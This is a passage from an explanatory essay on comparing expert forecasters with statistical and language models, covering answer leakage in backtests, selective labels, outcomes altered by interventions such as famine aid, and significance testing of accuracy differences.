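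Rerunning old cases can also show that a developer has chosen the wrong thing to predict. Many sepsis models are trained to predict when a patient will meet Sepsis-3, a definition that requires signs of failing organs as well as infection. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues turned eight real sepsis cases into vignettes and asked 153 clinicians at three American medical centres when they would start antibiotics (*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 2025). On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

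If a model sounds an alert four hours before the formal onset, a test against Sepsis-3 would count that as a four-hour warning, yet these clinicians would typically have started treatment three hours before the alert. In the Michigan hospital's records, too, doctors had usually acted before patients met the criteria. A model can therefore predict perfectly when patients will meet the definition without helping doctors decide when to treat, and a doctor who waited for its alert would treat later than without the model.

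Weissman and colleagues conclude that developers should predict outcomes that match decisions at the bedside. This is sound advice, but the time at which clinicians recommended treatment would be a poor replacement for the formal onset of sepsis, because a model trained to reproduce it would copy the clinicians' mistakes along with their judgement. All eight patients in the vignettes had sepsis, so a clinician who treats everybody early would score very well on these cases. Decoy cases, in which the patient turned out not to need antibiotics, would have shown how often the same clinicians would give them anyway.

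*A Quantitative Study of Decision Thresholds for Initiation of Antibiotics* (Taylor, Weissman and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how ready the clinicians were to treat. It also uses responses from 153 clinicians to eight vignettes, apparently from the same survey, and counts each hour as a separate decision to give antibiotics or wait. A model estimated the probability of infection at each hour. Clinicians tended to start treatment when that probability reached 69%, but the threshold was 55% for the most severely ill patients and 84% for the least. The clinicians' own estimates of the probability may have been quite different from the model's. Still, the spread shows how far assuming a single threshold could lead an analyst to misinterpret such decisions.

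### How the answer reaches the model

A model can't have hindsight bias in Fischhoff's sense, but information from after the cut-off can still reach it. The developer of an ordinary statistical model can usually refit it on data that stop before each test case. Doing this would be expensive with a commercial language model, whose training data include much of the internet up to some date. Language models also often search the web while forecasting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of the resulting leaks.

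| Source of the leak | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | GPT-4o, with an official cut-off of October 2023, gave the date of a summit in November 2023 when a prompt moved its supposed cut-off to that month | Use cases from after the model's release, or at least several months after its stated cut-off |
| Revised data | In 2002 Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the originals | Use the figures as first published |
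| Web pages | A page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel prize announced that October | Search only copies of pages saved before the cut-off |
| Search ranking | A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, gave prominence to the city's virology institute | Rank results with a method that uses no later data |
| Choice of questions | "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", used in a test run in 2025 | Keep only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test |
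| Other people's forecasts | A prediction market's price on the same question | Block it, or give it to both sides and measure the improvement on it |

The question about the Queen reveals its answer because she would have turned 100 in 2026, so it could have been resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues estimated that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way. The summit example is less certain, because newspapers had already discussed the meeting in October and the model may have guessed the date.

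The most likely problem for the health ministry is revised data. Clinics often report cases late, so the March total in today's database may be well above the one an officer saw in April. A model given today's total would be using cases that had not yet been counted in April. A language model's training data are unlikely to include the shortages themselves unless a newspaper covered them, but they may well include an outbreak that caused the shortages.

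Filtering out pages that reveal the answer can bias the test in the model's favour. An article updated after the event may originally have suggested the wrong outcome. If it is deleted, the model doesn't receive misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a test that applies most of these remedies. It has 287 questions as they stood on 1 July 2026, on matters such as central bank decisions and company earnings. The models can search an archive of about 20 million news pages, all saved before that date, and old versions of Wikipedia articles. They can also search the live web, but another language model first reads each page and withholds it if it contains later information or if its date remains unclear. This second model is shown neither the question nor the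 answer. In a rival system, the filter was given the answer, and it withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast had turned out to be right.

The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When Wang and colleagues had it recheck 3,087 pages with more effort, it found only 14 that it had wrongly let through as free of later information. The archive provides a stronger check because it cannot contain later pages. Searching the archive alone produced about four fifths of the improvement that the models got from searching both sources, so little of that improvement can have come from leaks on the web.

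Leakage from training data is harder to rule out. Wang and colleagues also ran the models without any search, and the best one had a Brier score of about 0.20, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. They take this as a sign that none of the models knew the outcomes, but a model that knew one answer in ten and scored 0.22 on the rest would also score about 0.20. The best model in this check, Claude Opus 5.5, also had the latest stated cut-off, June 2026, which leaves no margin before 1 July. It may have done better because it had legitimate news from the spring or because a few later facts got into its training data, and we can't tell which from the score. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions were written with the outcome visible, which carries the same risk as using a compiler who knows how the case ended.

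The check is still worth copying. A developer can give the model only the question, without the case file. If the model does well without the file, either the questions are easy or the answers have leaked.

### Language models against the best human forecasters

A live tournament avoids all these leaks except the copying of other people's forecasts, because the events have not happened yet. The newest results put language models about level with expert forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots that people enter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the summer 2026 round by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026.

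The best individual forecasters are still human. Professionals took the top four places in the combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters a good deal, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024 and that the questions did not come from decision-makers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection about the source of the questions matters to any office thinking of buying a model.

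The health officer wants to know whether the border clinic will run out of one antibiotic by June. No market lists that question and no newspaper covers it, so a model's skill at finding and weighing public news helps little. Public question sets also cover subjects unevenly. Paleka and colleagues point out that about half of the 6,402 questions in one ForecastBench set came from a single database of armed conflicts. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the models' average score was well above a constant 50% forecast's on health questions, but slightly below it on weather and culture. Those last two results are rough because there were only 13 weather questions and 16 on culture, but a good overall score is still weak evidence of skill on any particular subject.

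Tournaments also use a different baseline, professional forecasters. These forecasters are probably better than most offices at turning public evidence into probabilities, so a model could lose to them and still beat the office. But they know nothing about the district, so beating them doesn't show that a model would beat an officer who can phone a nurse. A tournament result can justify the expense of testing a model on the office's own cases, but it can't replace that test.

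Even an accurate probability may not be enough to make a decision. In the essay *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that the probability of one outcome is little use by itself, and that people making a choice need to know why something is likely and what would change it. He expects AI to help because it can answer far more follow-up questions than a panel of people could. To test whether it does, a developer would have to record what the experts decide in each old case as well as what they forecast.

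### How a rerun differs from the job

Experts may take less care with past cases than they would at work, because a mistake won't leave anyone without medicine. This makes the model look better by comparison. But low stakes can also make experts less afraid of blame. An officer who always overstates demand at work, so that no clinic can accuse her of neglect, may give her honest estimate in a rerun. Her forecasts will then look better than the ones her office uses, and the model's added value will look too small.

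Repeating past cases usually favours the experts, because volunteers have tidier files and more time than people on the job. Setting a strict time limit and leaving the files as messy as the officer would have found them make the conditions more alike. If each volunteer has to read forty files in a row, the model can have the advantage instead, because only the volunteers get tired.

Experts lose private information when they work from a file, which favours the model, often by more than the other differences do. They can't hear a nurse's tone of voice, see the patient or ask for more information. The developer can restore part of this by letting experts request documents and giving both them and the model any that existed before the cut-off. Requests that can't be met are worth recording. If most officers want to telephone the border clinic before giving a forecast, the rerun has probably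 removed something they rely on in practice, and the ministry would need to log forecasts on live shipments to find out how much the calls improve the forecasts.

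## When earlier decisions hid or changed the outcomes

Scoring a forecast requires knowing what happened, but the expert's decision can hide the outcome. If a doctor orders no test, nobody learns whether the patient was ill, and if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. The decision can also change the outcome. If an aid agency believes a famine warning and sends food, the famine may not come, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. Changed outcomes are harder to notice than hidden ones because they leave no gaps in the data.

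### Outcomes that nobody saw

Machine-learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label. They use the term "selective labels" when outcomes exist only for the cases that earlier decision-makers chose to act on. A bank, for example, sees whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Suppose a ministry's drug inspector reads the paperwork for 1,000 batches of medicine and sends 300 to a laboratory, which tests whether each one is substandard. The other 700 go to clinics and are never tested. A developer's model would also have picked 300 batches, but not all the same ones.

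| Who would test the batch | Batches | Substandard |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector and model | 200 | 120 |
| Inspector only | 100 | 20 |
| Model only | 100 | unknown |
| Neither | 600 | unknown |

The developer wants to compare their accuracy, the share of batches each handled correctly by testing the bad ones and passing the good ones.

Dropping the untested batches, the easiest approach, gives a badly wrong answer. Of the 300 tested batches, the inspector was right about the 140 bad ones, or 47%. The model was right about 200, or 67%, because it would have tested 120 of the bad batches and passed 80 of the good ones. Its 20-point lead is an artefact of the sample, which includes all the inspector's false alarms but leaves out any false alarms among the 100 batches that only the model picked.

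Counting every untested batch as good creates the opposite error. All 100 batches that only the model picked count as false alarms, and the model scores four points below the inspector. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study this mistake in medicine, where untested patients are often recorded as healthy. If doctors test some groups less than others, a model trained on these records can underestimate illness in the groups tested less.

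A more cautious version, described in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), counts a case as negative only when several decision-makers consistently reject cases like it. This assumes that experts are right when they agree, which is a poor assumption for a study of how good the experts are.

Some outcomes remain hidden after a model takes over the decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model decides whom to accept and is then retrained only on the people it accepted. On that sample, a larger coefficient always produces a smaller error, so retraining raises the coefficient to the largest value allowed, whether or not this improves decisions about everyone else.

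### Using the outcomes of a lenient decision-maker

Where several people decide similar cases, some are usually more lenient, and their records contain outcomes that stricter colleagues never saw. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses these differences in a method called contraction. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 miss theirs.

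1. Take the 900 people whom the lenient judge released. The court knows what all of them did.
2. Have the model rank them by risk, using only what their files contained when the judge decided.
3. Remove the riskiest until as many remain as the strict judge released. Here that means removing 200 and keeping 700.
4. Count the missed court dates among those who remain. Suppose there are 80.
5. Compare this with the strict judge's 105.

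At the same release rate, using the model leads to 25 fewer missed court dates per 1,000 defendants. This comparison doesn't require guessing what a detained person would have done, because step 3 only removes people from a group whose outcomes are recorded.

Contraction depends on the random assignment of cases, which makes the two caseloads alike even in ways the files don't record. If the lenient judge handled mostly shoplifters, the comparison would be invalid. The method also can't test a release rate above the lenient judge's 90%, and the results are noisy unless that judge has decided many cases.

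The result also partly reflects the lenient judge's decisions. The judge had already detained 100 people before the model ranked anyone, perhaps because of something in the courtroom that was not in the files. The model alone might have released some of them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) therefore describes such estimates as one point in the range of values the data allow.

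### Judges and an algorithm in New York City

The best-known use of these ideas is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compared an algorithm with New York City judges deciding whether to jail defendants before trial. The algorithm used each defendant's file to predict what the defendant would do if released. The main outcome was failure to appear in court, which the paper calls "crime". Like Rambachan, the researchers relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges and differences in the judges' leniency.

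In one simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

Contraction alone cannot produce these figures. An algorithm that jails as many people as the judges, but different ones, must release some people whom the judges detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done. The simulation estimates their behaviour from that of released defendants with similar files. If the judges detained people riskier than their files suggested, the true gains are smaller. Contraction needs no such estimate, but it addresses only the narrower question of whom a strict judge should detain beyond those a lenient judge already has.

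Judges see things that the files omit, such as whether a defendant's family came to court or how the defendant behaved there, and this information might make their decisions better or worse. Comparing judges with similar caseloads deals with part of the problem, because strict judges also see defendants in person and can use what they notice. If the algorithm still does better at the same release rate, the strict judges' extra information didn't make up for the algorithm's advantage.

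Judges may also have aims other than reducing missed court dates. They may care most about violence or racial inequality, and Kleinberg and colleagues checked both. In their simulations, violent crime fell along with every other category of crime, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. But judges may have other aims that the study did not measure. As in Rambachan's test, a judge who knowingly takes a higher risk to keep a parent with their young children can be mistaken for a poor forecaster.

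The Dane County trial, where the formula alone would have done worse than the judges, does not contradict these results because it tested a different formula. It is still a reason for caution, because judges in the trial often disregarded the recommendation they saw, while the simulated gains were calculated as if the algorithm's ranking determined who goes to jail.

### Bounding the difference directly

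Many offices have only one inspector, or no record of who made each decision. In those offices, a developer can still work out the best and worst results that the missing outcomes allow. In the example of the 1,000 batches, let *k* be the number of substandard batches among the 100 that only the model picked, and *m* the number among the 600 that neither picked.

> inspector's correct calls = 120 + 20 + (100 − k) + (600 − m) = 840 − k − m
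>
> model's correct calls = 120 + 80 + k + (600 − m) = 800 + k − m
>
> model minus inspector = 2k − 40

The 600 batches don't affect the difference in accuracy because the inspector and the model agreed on each one, so they were either both right or both wrong. Since *k* is between 0 and 100, the model's accuracy is between 4 points lower and 16 points higher than the inspector's. The model is more accurate if *k* is above 20.

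Guerdan and colleagues developed this approach because the usual one, which finds a range for each side and then subtracts, wastes information. The inspector's accuracy could be anywhere from 14% to 84% and the model's from 20% to 90%, so subtracting puts the difference between −64 and +76 points. Neither extreme is possible. To get −64, the developer would have to assume that all 600 batches are bad when scoring the model but good when scoring the inspector.

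The break-even point is 20 because the inspector and the model each select 300 batches for testing, 200 of them the same. The better one is therefore whichever finds more bad batches in its other 100, and the inspector found 20. This holds however much worse it is to miss a bad batch than to waste a test, because both use the same number of tests. If the model selected 400 batches, the developer would have to decide how many wasted tests to accept for each extra bad batch found.

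Direct comparison does not help with some measures. For example, the share of tested batches that turn out to be bad is 47% for the inspector and between 40% and 73% for the model. This calculation does not include the 600 batches, so they cannot cancel out in the comparison.

### Narrowing the range

A range from −4 to +16 leaves the ministry unsure whether to use the model. Only information about *k* will help, and there are three ways to get some.

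**Differences in leniency.** Suppose the ministry also gave 1,000 batches, chosen at random, to a second inspector who tests more freely. The model picks 300 of these as well. The second inspector tested 260 of the 300 and found 145 bad ones. The remaining 40 could all be good or all be bad, so the model's picks included between 145 and 185 bad batches. Apart from chance, the model's 300 picks from the first inspector's batches should include about as many. The first inspector found 120 bad batches among those picks, so *k* is between 25 and 65, and the model is ahead by 1 to 9 points. This works even if the second inspector judges batches poorly, because it depends only on having more laboratory results.

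The developer can also assume a limit on how far the untested batches differ from tested ones that look the same on paper. Of the model's picks that the inspector tested, 60% were bad. If the paperwork contained everything that influenced the inspector, and all the model's picks looked alike in it, the untested picks should be bad just as often. Then *k* is 60 and the model leads by 8 points.

That assumption is strong. Coston (2021), in *Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding*, explains that valid predictions of this kind generally require data on every factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains a single answer only when the recorded data account for who was selected, and a range when the decision-maker may have seen information that was not recorded. For example,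 the inspector may have passed some batches because their seals were intact, which nobody recorded.

Rambachan and colleagues therefore assume a limit on the difference instead of assuming there is none. If the untested batches are no more likely to be bad than the tested ones, and at most 30 percentage points less likely, *k* lies between 30 and 60 and the model leads by 2 to 8 points. The developer can also calculate how large the difference would have to be to eliminate the lead. Here it is 40 points, because the model and the inspector tie when 20% of the untested batches are bad. People who know the job can then discuss whether looking at the seals could separate good batches from bad ones that sharply.

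Rambachan and colleagues tried this on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. Changing their assumptions about the applicants without loans considerably changed which applicants their credit scores rated as likely to default. In an analysis that ignored hidden factors, a benchmark score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes than for those with lower ones. The researchers calculated how strong the hidden factors would have to be for this gap to vanish among all applicants.

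Loans also show why such limits are hard to set. An outcome can be missing because the bank refused the loan or because the applicant turned down its terms. A researcher who understands the bank may know little about the applicants. A substitute outcome, such as whether the person defaulted on credit from another lender, can sometimes help if it is closely enough related to the missing one.

The most direct solution is to collect some of the missing outcomes by testing batches at random. If the ministry tests 25 of the 100 batches that only the model picked, and ten are bad, the best estimate of *k*, the number of bad batches among those 100, is 40. Values from about 23 to 57 are plausible, and all of them favour the model. Testing batches from the other 600 would show how many bad ones the inspector and the model both miss, which is worth knowing but would not show which of them is more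 accurate.

Checking hidden outcomes costs money and is sometimes unacceptable. A laboratory can test a few extra batches, but a court will not release people it considers dangerous just to complete a data set. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) shows how to balance the losses from collecting outcomes against their later usefulness. When the decision-maker has no information that distinguishes one case from another, the best policy is to accept cases readily at first and become stricter as outcomes accumulate.

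### An application to health care

Guerdan and colleagues applied their bounds to about 48,000 records of patients considered for a programme of extra care for people at high risk. Doctors saw an algorithm's risk score and talked to the patients before deciding whom to enrol. The proposed alternative was to enrol patients automatically if the algorithm predicted costs above a threshold. The study therefore compared the algorithm alone with doctors who had already seen its scores.

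The data did not identify the doctors, so the researchers could not use differences in leniency. Instead, they assumed a limit on how far hidden factors could have changed the odds that a doctor enrolled a patient. For each policy, they then asked what share of the patients it would leave out did not need the programme. By this measure, the algorithm alone did worse than doctors using the algorithm. The direct bounds supported this conclusion for every group except White patients under 65, while separate bounds supported it only for patients aged 65 and over.

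The algorithm alone also had higher expected costs when leaving out a sick patient was assigned ten times the cost of enrolling a healthy one. Direct comparison helped most in that case, because most of the uncertainty came from patients whom both policies leave out, and their contribution cancels when the two policies are compared.

The records were synthetic, with the same averages and covariances as the real data, so Guerdan and colleagues do not treat the result as a verdict on the actual programme. In their simulations with small samples, the wide ranges from separate bounding were also more likely than the narrower bounds to contain the true difference, because they left more room for estimation error.

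### When the response changed the outcome

Suppose analysts at a famine warning service such as FEWS NET put the risk of a food crisis at 75% in each of 20 districts, and an agency sends food to all of them. Without the food, 15 districts would have had a crisis. The food prevents nine of those crises, and six occur. A model trained on earlier years, when aid also followed warnings, had estimated the risk in the same districts at 30%.

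| Forecast | Brier score against what happened | Brier score against what would have happened without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts, 75% | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Model, 30% | 0.21 | 0.39 |

The model has learned how often crises occur when aid arrives, but an agency deciding whether to send food needs to know how often they would occur without it. So the model looks far better than the analysts when both are scored against the record, but if the agency switched to it and acted only on risks above 50%, it would send no food and 15 districts would go hungry.

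Bounds are less useful here because a developer would have to treat the outcome without aid as unknown in all 20 districts, which are the ones where the forecasts matter most. The developer could instead find places that received no aid, estimate the aid's effect, or score the forecasts on something that happened before the aid arrived.

Some districts receive a warning but no food, perhaps because the money ran out. If the analysts gave 75% to several such districts and about three quarters of them had a crisis, their forecasts were good. This assumes that the districts missed out for reasons unrelated to their risk. Agencies tend to help the worst-off places first, so the districts left over may have been safer, which would make the analysts look alarmist. If fighting kept the food out, the bias would probably go the other way. Food sent to one district can also lower prices in the next,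 in which case even the district without aid does not show what would have happened if nobody had acted.

A developer who knows how well aid works can instead add back the crises it prevented:

> crises without aid = crises observed / (1 − share of crises that aid prevents)

If six crises occurred and aid prevents 60% of crises, there would have been 6/0.4, or 15, without aid. If aid prevents 50%, the figure is 12, and at 70% it is 20, which would mean a crisis in every district. The best estimates of this percentage come from programmes that assigned aid at random, but even these apply only if aid works about as well in the new districts as it did in those programmes. We can use the total to check whether 75% was about the right level of risk, but not to identify which nine districts the food saved or whether the analysts ranked the districts correctly.

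Scoring forecasts on early indicators avoids the need to estimate the effect of the response. Analysts who expect a food crisis usually expect a failed harvest or a rise in grain prices first, so the developer can score their forecasts of those. The indicator must be determined before the response can affect it. Rainfall meets this condition, but prices may not, since traders may lower them as soon as an agency announces a food shipment. The indicator must also be closely connected to the harm. Scoring on the harvest gives full credit to an analyst who correctly predicts its failure but misjudges how well families will cope, and therefore the hunger that follows.

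Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 90% chance of dying, doctors therefore withhold treatment, and 90% of the group die. The model appears perfectly calibrated, even if treatment would have saved half of them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, 2025) shows that a model can discriminate well or be well calibrated after its introduction and still harm patients, so good scores at that stage are weak evidence that it helps.

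Expert decisions can hide outcomes when no model is involved, too. After a cardiac arrest, some patients remain in a coma, and doctors may withdraw life support if they expect no neurological recovery. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) uses these patients as a case study because, once treatment is withdrawn, nobody can see whether the patient would have recovered. The death seems to confirm the prognosis, and a model trained to count such deaths as failures to recover would reproduce the doctors' pessimism as well as their knowledge.

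Statistical corrections are hard to justify for these patients, according to *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026). The outcome is missing because of the same kind of judgement that the model is meant to support, and doctors may have relied on bedside signs that were never recorded. The study therefore uses ordinary accuracy measures only for patients whose outcome is certain. For the rest, it relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened with continued treatment.

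Reporting the two groups separately at least shows how much of a model's score depends on guesses. But if the experts who supply the guesses are as pessimistic as the doctors who withdrew treatment, a model that is too pessimistic will still look accurate.

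## Testing whether a difference in accuracy is real

Even if a model and an expert were equally accurate, one would almost always have the lower average error in any set of cases. A developer who finds that the model has the lower error has to check whether chance could easily have produced the difference.

### Comparing case by case

Suppose experts at a famine warning office estimate the probability of a food crisis in each of 40 districts every four months. After two years they have made six rounds of forecasts, or 240 in total, and a developer has run a model on the same cases. The experts' average Brier score is 0.18 and the model's is 0.16, an improvement of 0.02.

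Scores vary a great deal from case to case, because some districts are hard for anyone to forecast. Suppose each side's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the developer treats the two averages as unrelated, the standard error of the gain, which measures how much it would vary by chance between sets of cases, is 0.023. That is larger than the gain itself. But the experts and the model tend to do badly in the same districts, and subtracting one score from the other in each case removes the difficulty they share. If their scores have a correlation of 0.82, the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.15:

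> standard error = 0.15 / √240 = 0.0097

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this pairing for comparisons of language models, because it increases precision without requiring more questions whenever the same questions are hard for both forecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) gives the extreme example of one model beating another by the same tiny amount on every question. A paired test will detect that lead however much the questions vary in difficulty.

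Dividing the gain by its standard error gives a t value of about 2.1. Researchers usually call a difference significant when t is above about 2, because luck alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about one time in 20. By this test, the model is more accurate than the experts.

### Forty districts in one drought

The calculation assumes that the 240 cases are independent, but districts in the same round share weather, prices and sometimes a war. If the model predicts a drought that the analysts miss, it will be more accurate than they are in dozens of districts at once. Pairing doesn't remove this dependence, because the drought affects the differences in accuracy between the model and the analysts.

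*What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026), a study of esports tournaments, gives a formula for how many independent trials a set of *N* correlated ones is worth:

> effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

If the differences within a round have a correlation of just 0.1, the 40 districts are worth 40/4.9, or about eight independent ones.

| Assumption | Effective cases | Standard error | t |
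|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 cases are independent | 240 | 0.0097 | 2.1 |
| Correlation of 0.1 within each round | 49 | 0.021 | 0.9 |

The gain could now easily be due to chance. Adding districts would hardly help, because at this correlation a round never gives more information than ten independent cases. Even with thousands of districts, six rounds would give a standard error of 0.019. More rounds would help, but the office would need about 28, or more than nine years of forecasts, for a gain of 0.02 to reach a t value of 2.

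The developer can avoid guessing the correlation by averaging the differences within each round and testing the six averages. Suppose these are +0.12, +0.02, +0.01, 0, −0.01 and −0.02. Their mean is 0.02 and their standard error is again 0.021, so t is about 1. With only six values, t has to exceed about 2.6 to be significant. The whole gain also comes from one round, since the other five average zero.

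This method allows for any dependence within a round but assumes that the rounds are independent. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to such methods, makes the same assumption about clusters, the groups into which an analyst divides the data. If one drought lasts for three rounds, those rounds belong in one cluster.

The correction can be large in real data. When Miller grouped a reading test's 9,622 questions by the 588 passages they were about, the standard error tripled. *EnergyBench* (2026), a comparison of electricity forecasts, estimates uncertainty by resampling whole days, because all forecasts for a day share the same weather. ForecastBench's tests treat questions as independent, and its developers acknowledge that this may make the results look more certain than they are.

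### The Diebold-Mariano test

When forecasts form a sequence over time, economists usually use the Diebold-Mariano test, published in 1995. It divides the average difference in loss by a standard error that allows for correlation between nearby periods:

> DM = average difference in loss / standard error of that average

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, stresses that the test needs only the forecast errors, so it works for expert judgement as well as for models. It assumes that the expected difference in accuracy stays the same over time, and that the correlation between the differences in two periods depends only on how far apart the periods are. These assumptions may fail if the expert is still learning or if the model is updated during the comparison. Diebold suggests plotting the differences to look for such changes.

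Overlapping forecasts need particular care because even ideal forecasts made *k* steps ahead can have errors that correlate across *k* − 1 steps (*Forecaster's Dilemma*, 2015). The National Hurricane Center issues a five-day forecast every six hours, which is 20 steps ahead, so one surprise can affect 20 forecasts in a row. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2024) show that the test gets worse at detecting real differences as the dependence grows, and beyond a certain point also starts to indicate differences that do not exist. For forecasters who cover many places, *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2020) develops versions of the test that allow for dependence between places, and uses them to compare the growth forecasts of the OECD and the IMF.

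A non-significant result does not show that two forecasters are equally good. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two kinds of neural network with the rule that tomorrow's share index will equal today's. Over 966 trading days the rule had slightly smaller errors than either network, but neither difference was significant. The study concludes that the test lacked the power to distinguish them. In the famine example, the 95% confidence interval based on the six round averages runs from about −0.03 to +0.07, so the model could be a good deal better than the experts or somewhat worse.

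### What this means for famines and outbreaks

If 5% of the office's 240 cases are crises, all 12 crises may belong to the same drought. The comparison then depends largely on how well the model and the experts predicted that drought. A developer should therefore report the number of separate droughts or outbreaks alongside the number of cases.

Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes a very large sample. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test of AI forecasting agents, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a gap between an agent and the market consensus takes about 2,200 predictions if the gap is 0.008 and 15,500 if it is 0.003. The famine office makes 120 predictions a year, so it would need about 18 years to make 2,200, even if its districts were independent.

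An average over all cases can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the common ones scores 0.125. A second forecaster knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the common ones. Their overall score is about 0.10, which looks better because lower scores are better.

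Scoring the rare events separately solves this, provided the developer uses what people knew beforehand to choose a group, such as all districts with a poor harvest. If the developer scored only the districts where a crisis occurred, anyone who always forecasts 100% would get a perfect score.

### When the expert's forecast is itself uncertain

The famine example has so far assumed that the experts recorded their probabilities. If the developer instead inferred them from wording or orders, the standard error leaves out the uncertainty in that inference. The developer should score the experts under every plausible reading and report the range of scores.

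Suppose an office's old reports called 120 events "unlikely", of which 12 happened; 80 "possible", of which 28 happened; and 40 "likely", of which 28 happened. The model's Brier score on the same events is 0.160.

| Reading of "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" | Experts' score | Model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 25%, 55% | 0.164 | +0.004 |
| 15%, 40%, 70% | 0.158 | −0.002 |
| 30%, 55%, 85% | 0.193 | +0.033 |

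The gain is between −0.002 and +0.033, depending on the reading, and each of these figures has its own standard error. The choice of reading would not matter if the model were clearly ahead in every row. With implied forecasts, each row would use a different assumption about the costs of shortage and surplus.

Random errors in the reconstruction do not cancel out, because they make the expert look worse. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that moving forecasts away from the long-run frequency costs a forecaster the mean square of the moves, and pays only if they track the outcomes. Errors in reading an old report carry the same cost but do not track the outcomes:

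> expected score of reconstructed forecast = score of true forecast + (standard deviation of the error)²

An error of 15 percentage points adds 0.0225 to the expert's score. This exceeds the gain of 0.02 in the famine example, so careless reconstruction alone could create such a lead.

With two readers, the developer can estimate how much their random error adds to the expert's score. If their probabilities for the same sentences typically differ by 20 percentage points, the mean squared difference is 0.04. Half of that, 0.02, is the penalty from one reader's random error. Averaging the two readers' probabilities halves the penalty to 0.01, which the developer can subtract from the expert's score. This doesn't correct for errors that both readers make, or for hindsight bias, which makes the expert look more accurate.

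### Categories, missing forecasts and hard cases

An expert who answers only "yes" or "no" is not claiming to be certain. If seven of ten "yes" answers prove right, treating each as a 100% forecast gives a Brier score of 0.30, while treating each as 70% gives 0.21. The developer can convert each answer to a probability using how often the event followed that answer in other rounds. Using the same round would base the expert's forecast on the outcomes it is meant to predict. It is also fair to round the model's probabilities to the expert's categories, as with verbal forecasts.

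Missing forecasts matter because people may skip the cases they find hardest. EnergyBench can leave out failed forecasts because it runs every model itself, so no entrant can choose which days to forecast. According to *EnergyBench*, a benchmark that accepts submitted forecasts has to penalise gaps, and Predico, one such benchmark, gives a missing forecast a score from the poor end of that day's results. A penalty makes sense in a contest, but to measure added value it is better to fill each gap with whatever the office did when its expert gave no forecast, such as keeping last round's phase. The developer should also report the result with those cases left out.

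Pairing the forecasts accounts for differences in difficulty when the expert and the model forecast all the same questions. When they answered different questions, the developer can subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty from the scores, based on how all forecasters did on it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes such a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which ForecastBench used for its leaderboard until March 2026. This adjustment works for a tournament with many entrants, but with only one expert and one model, there is no good way to tell whether a poor score reflects a hard question or a bad forecast.

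### Poor knowledge or poor use of numbers

An expert can correctly identify which districts are at greater risk and still assign inaccurate probabilities. Suppose an expert gives half the districts a 90% chance of crisis and the other half a 30% chance, but crises occur in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Analyst, as stated | 0.230 |
| Long-run frequency, 35% for every district | 0.228 |
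| Model | 0.190 |
| Analyst, with 90% changed to 60% and 30% to 10% | 0.165 |

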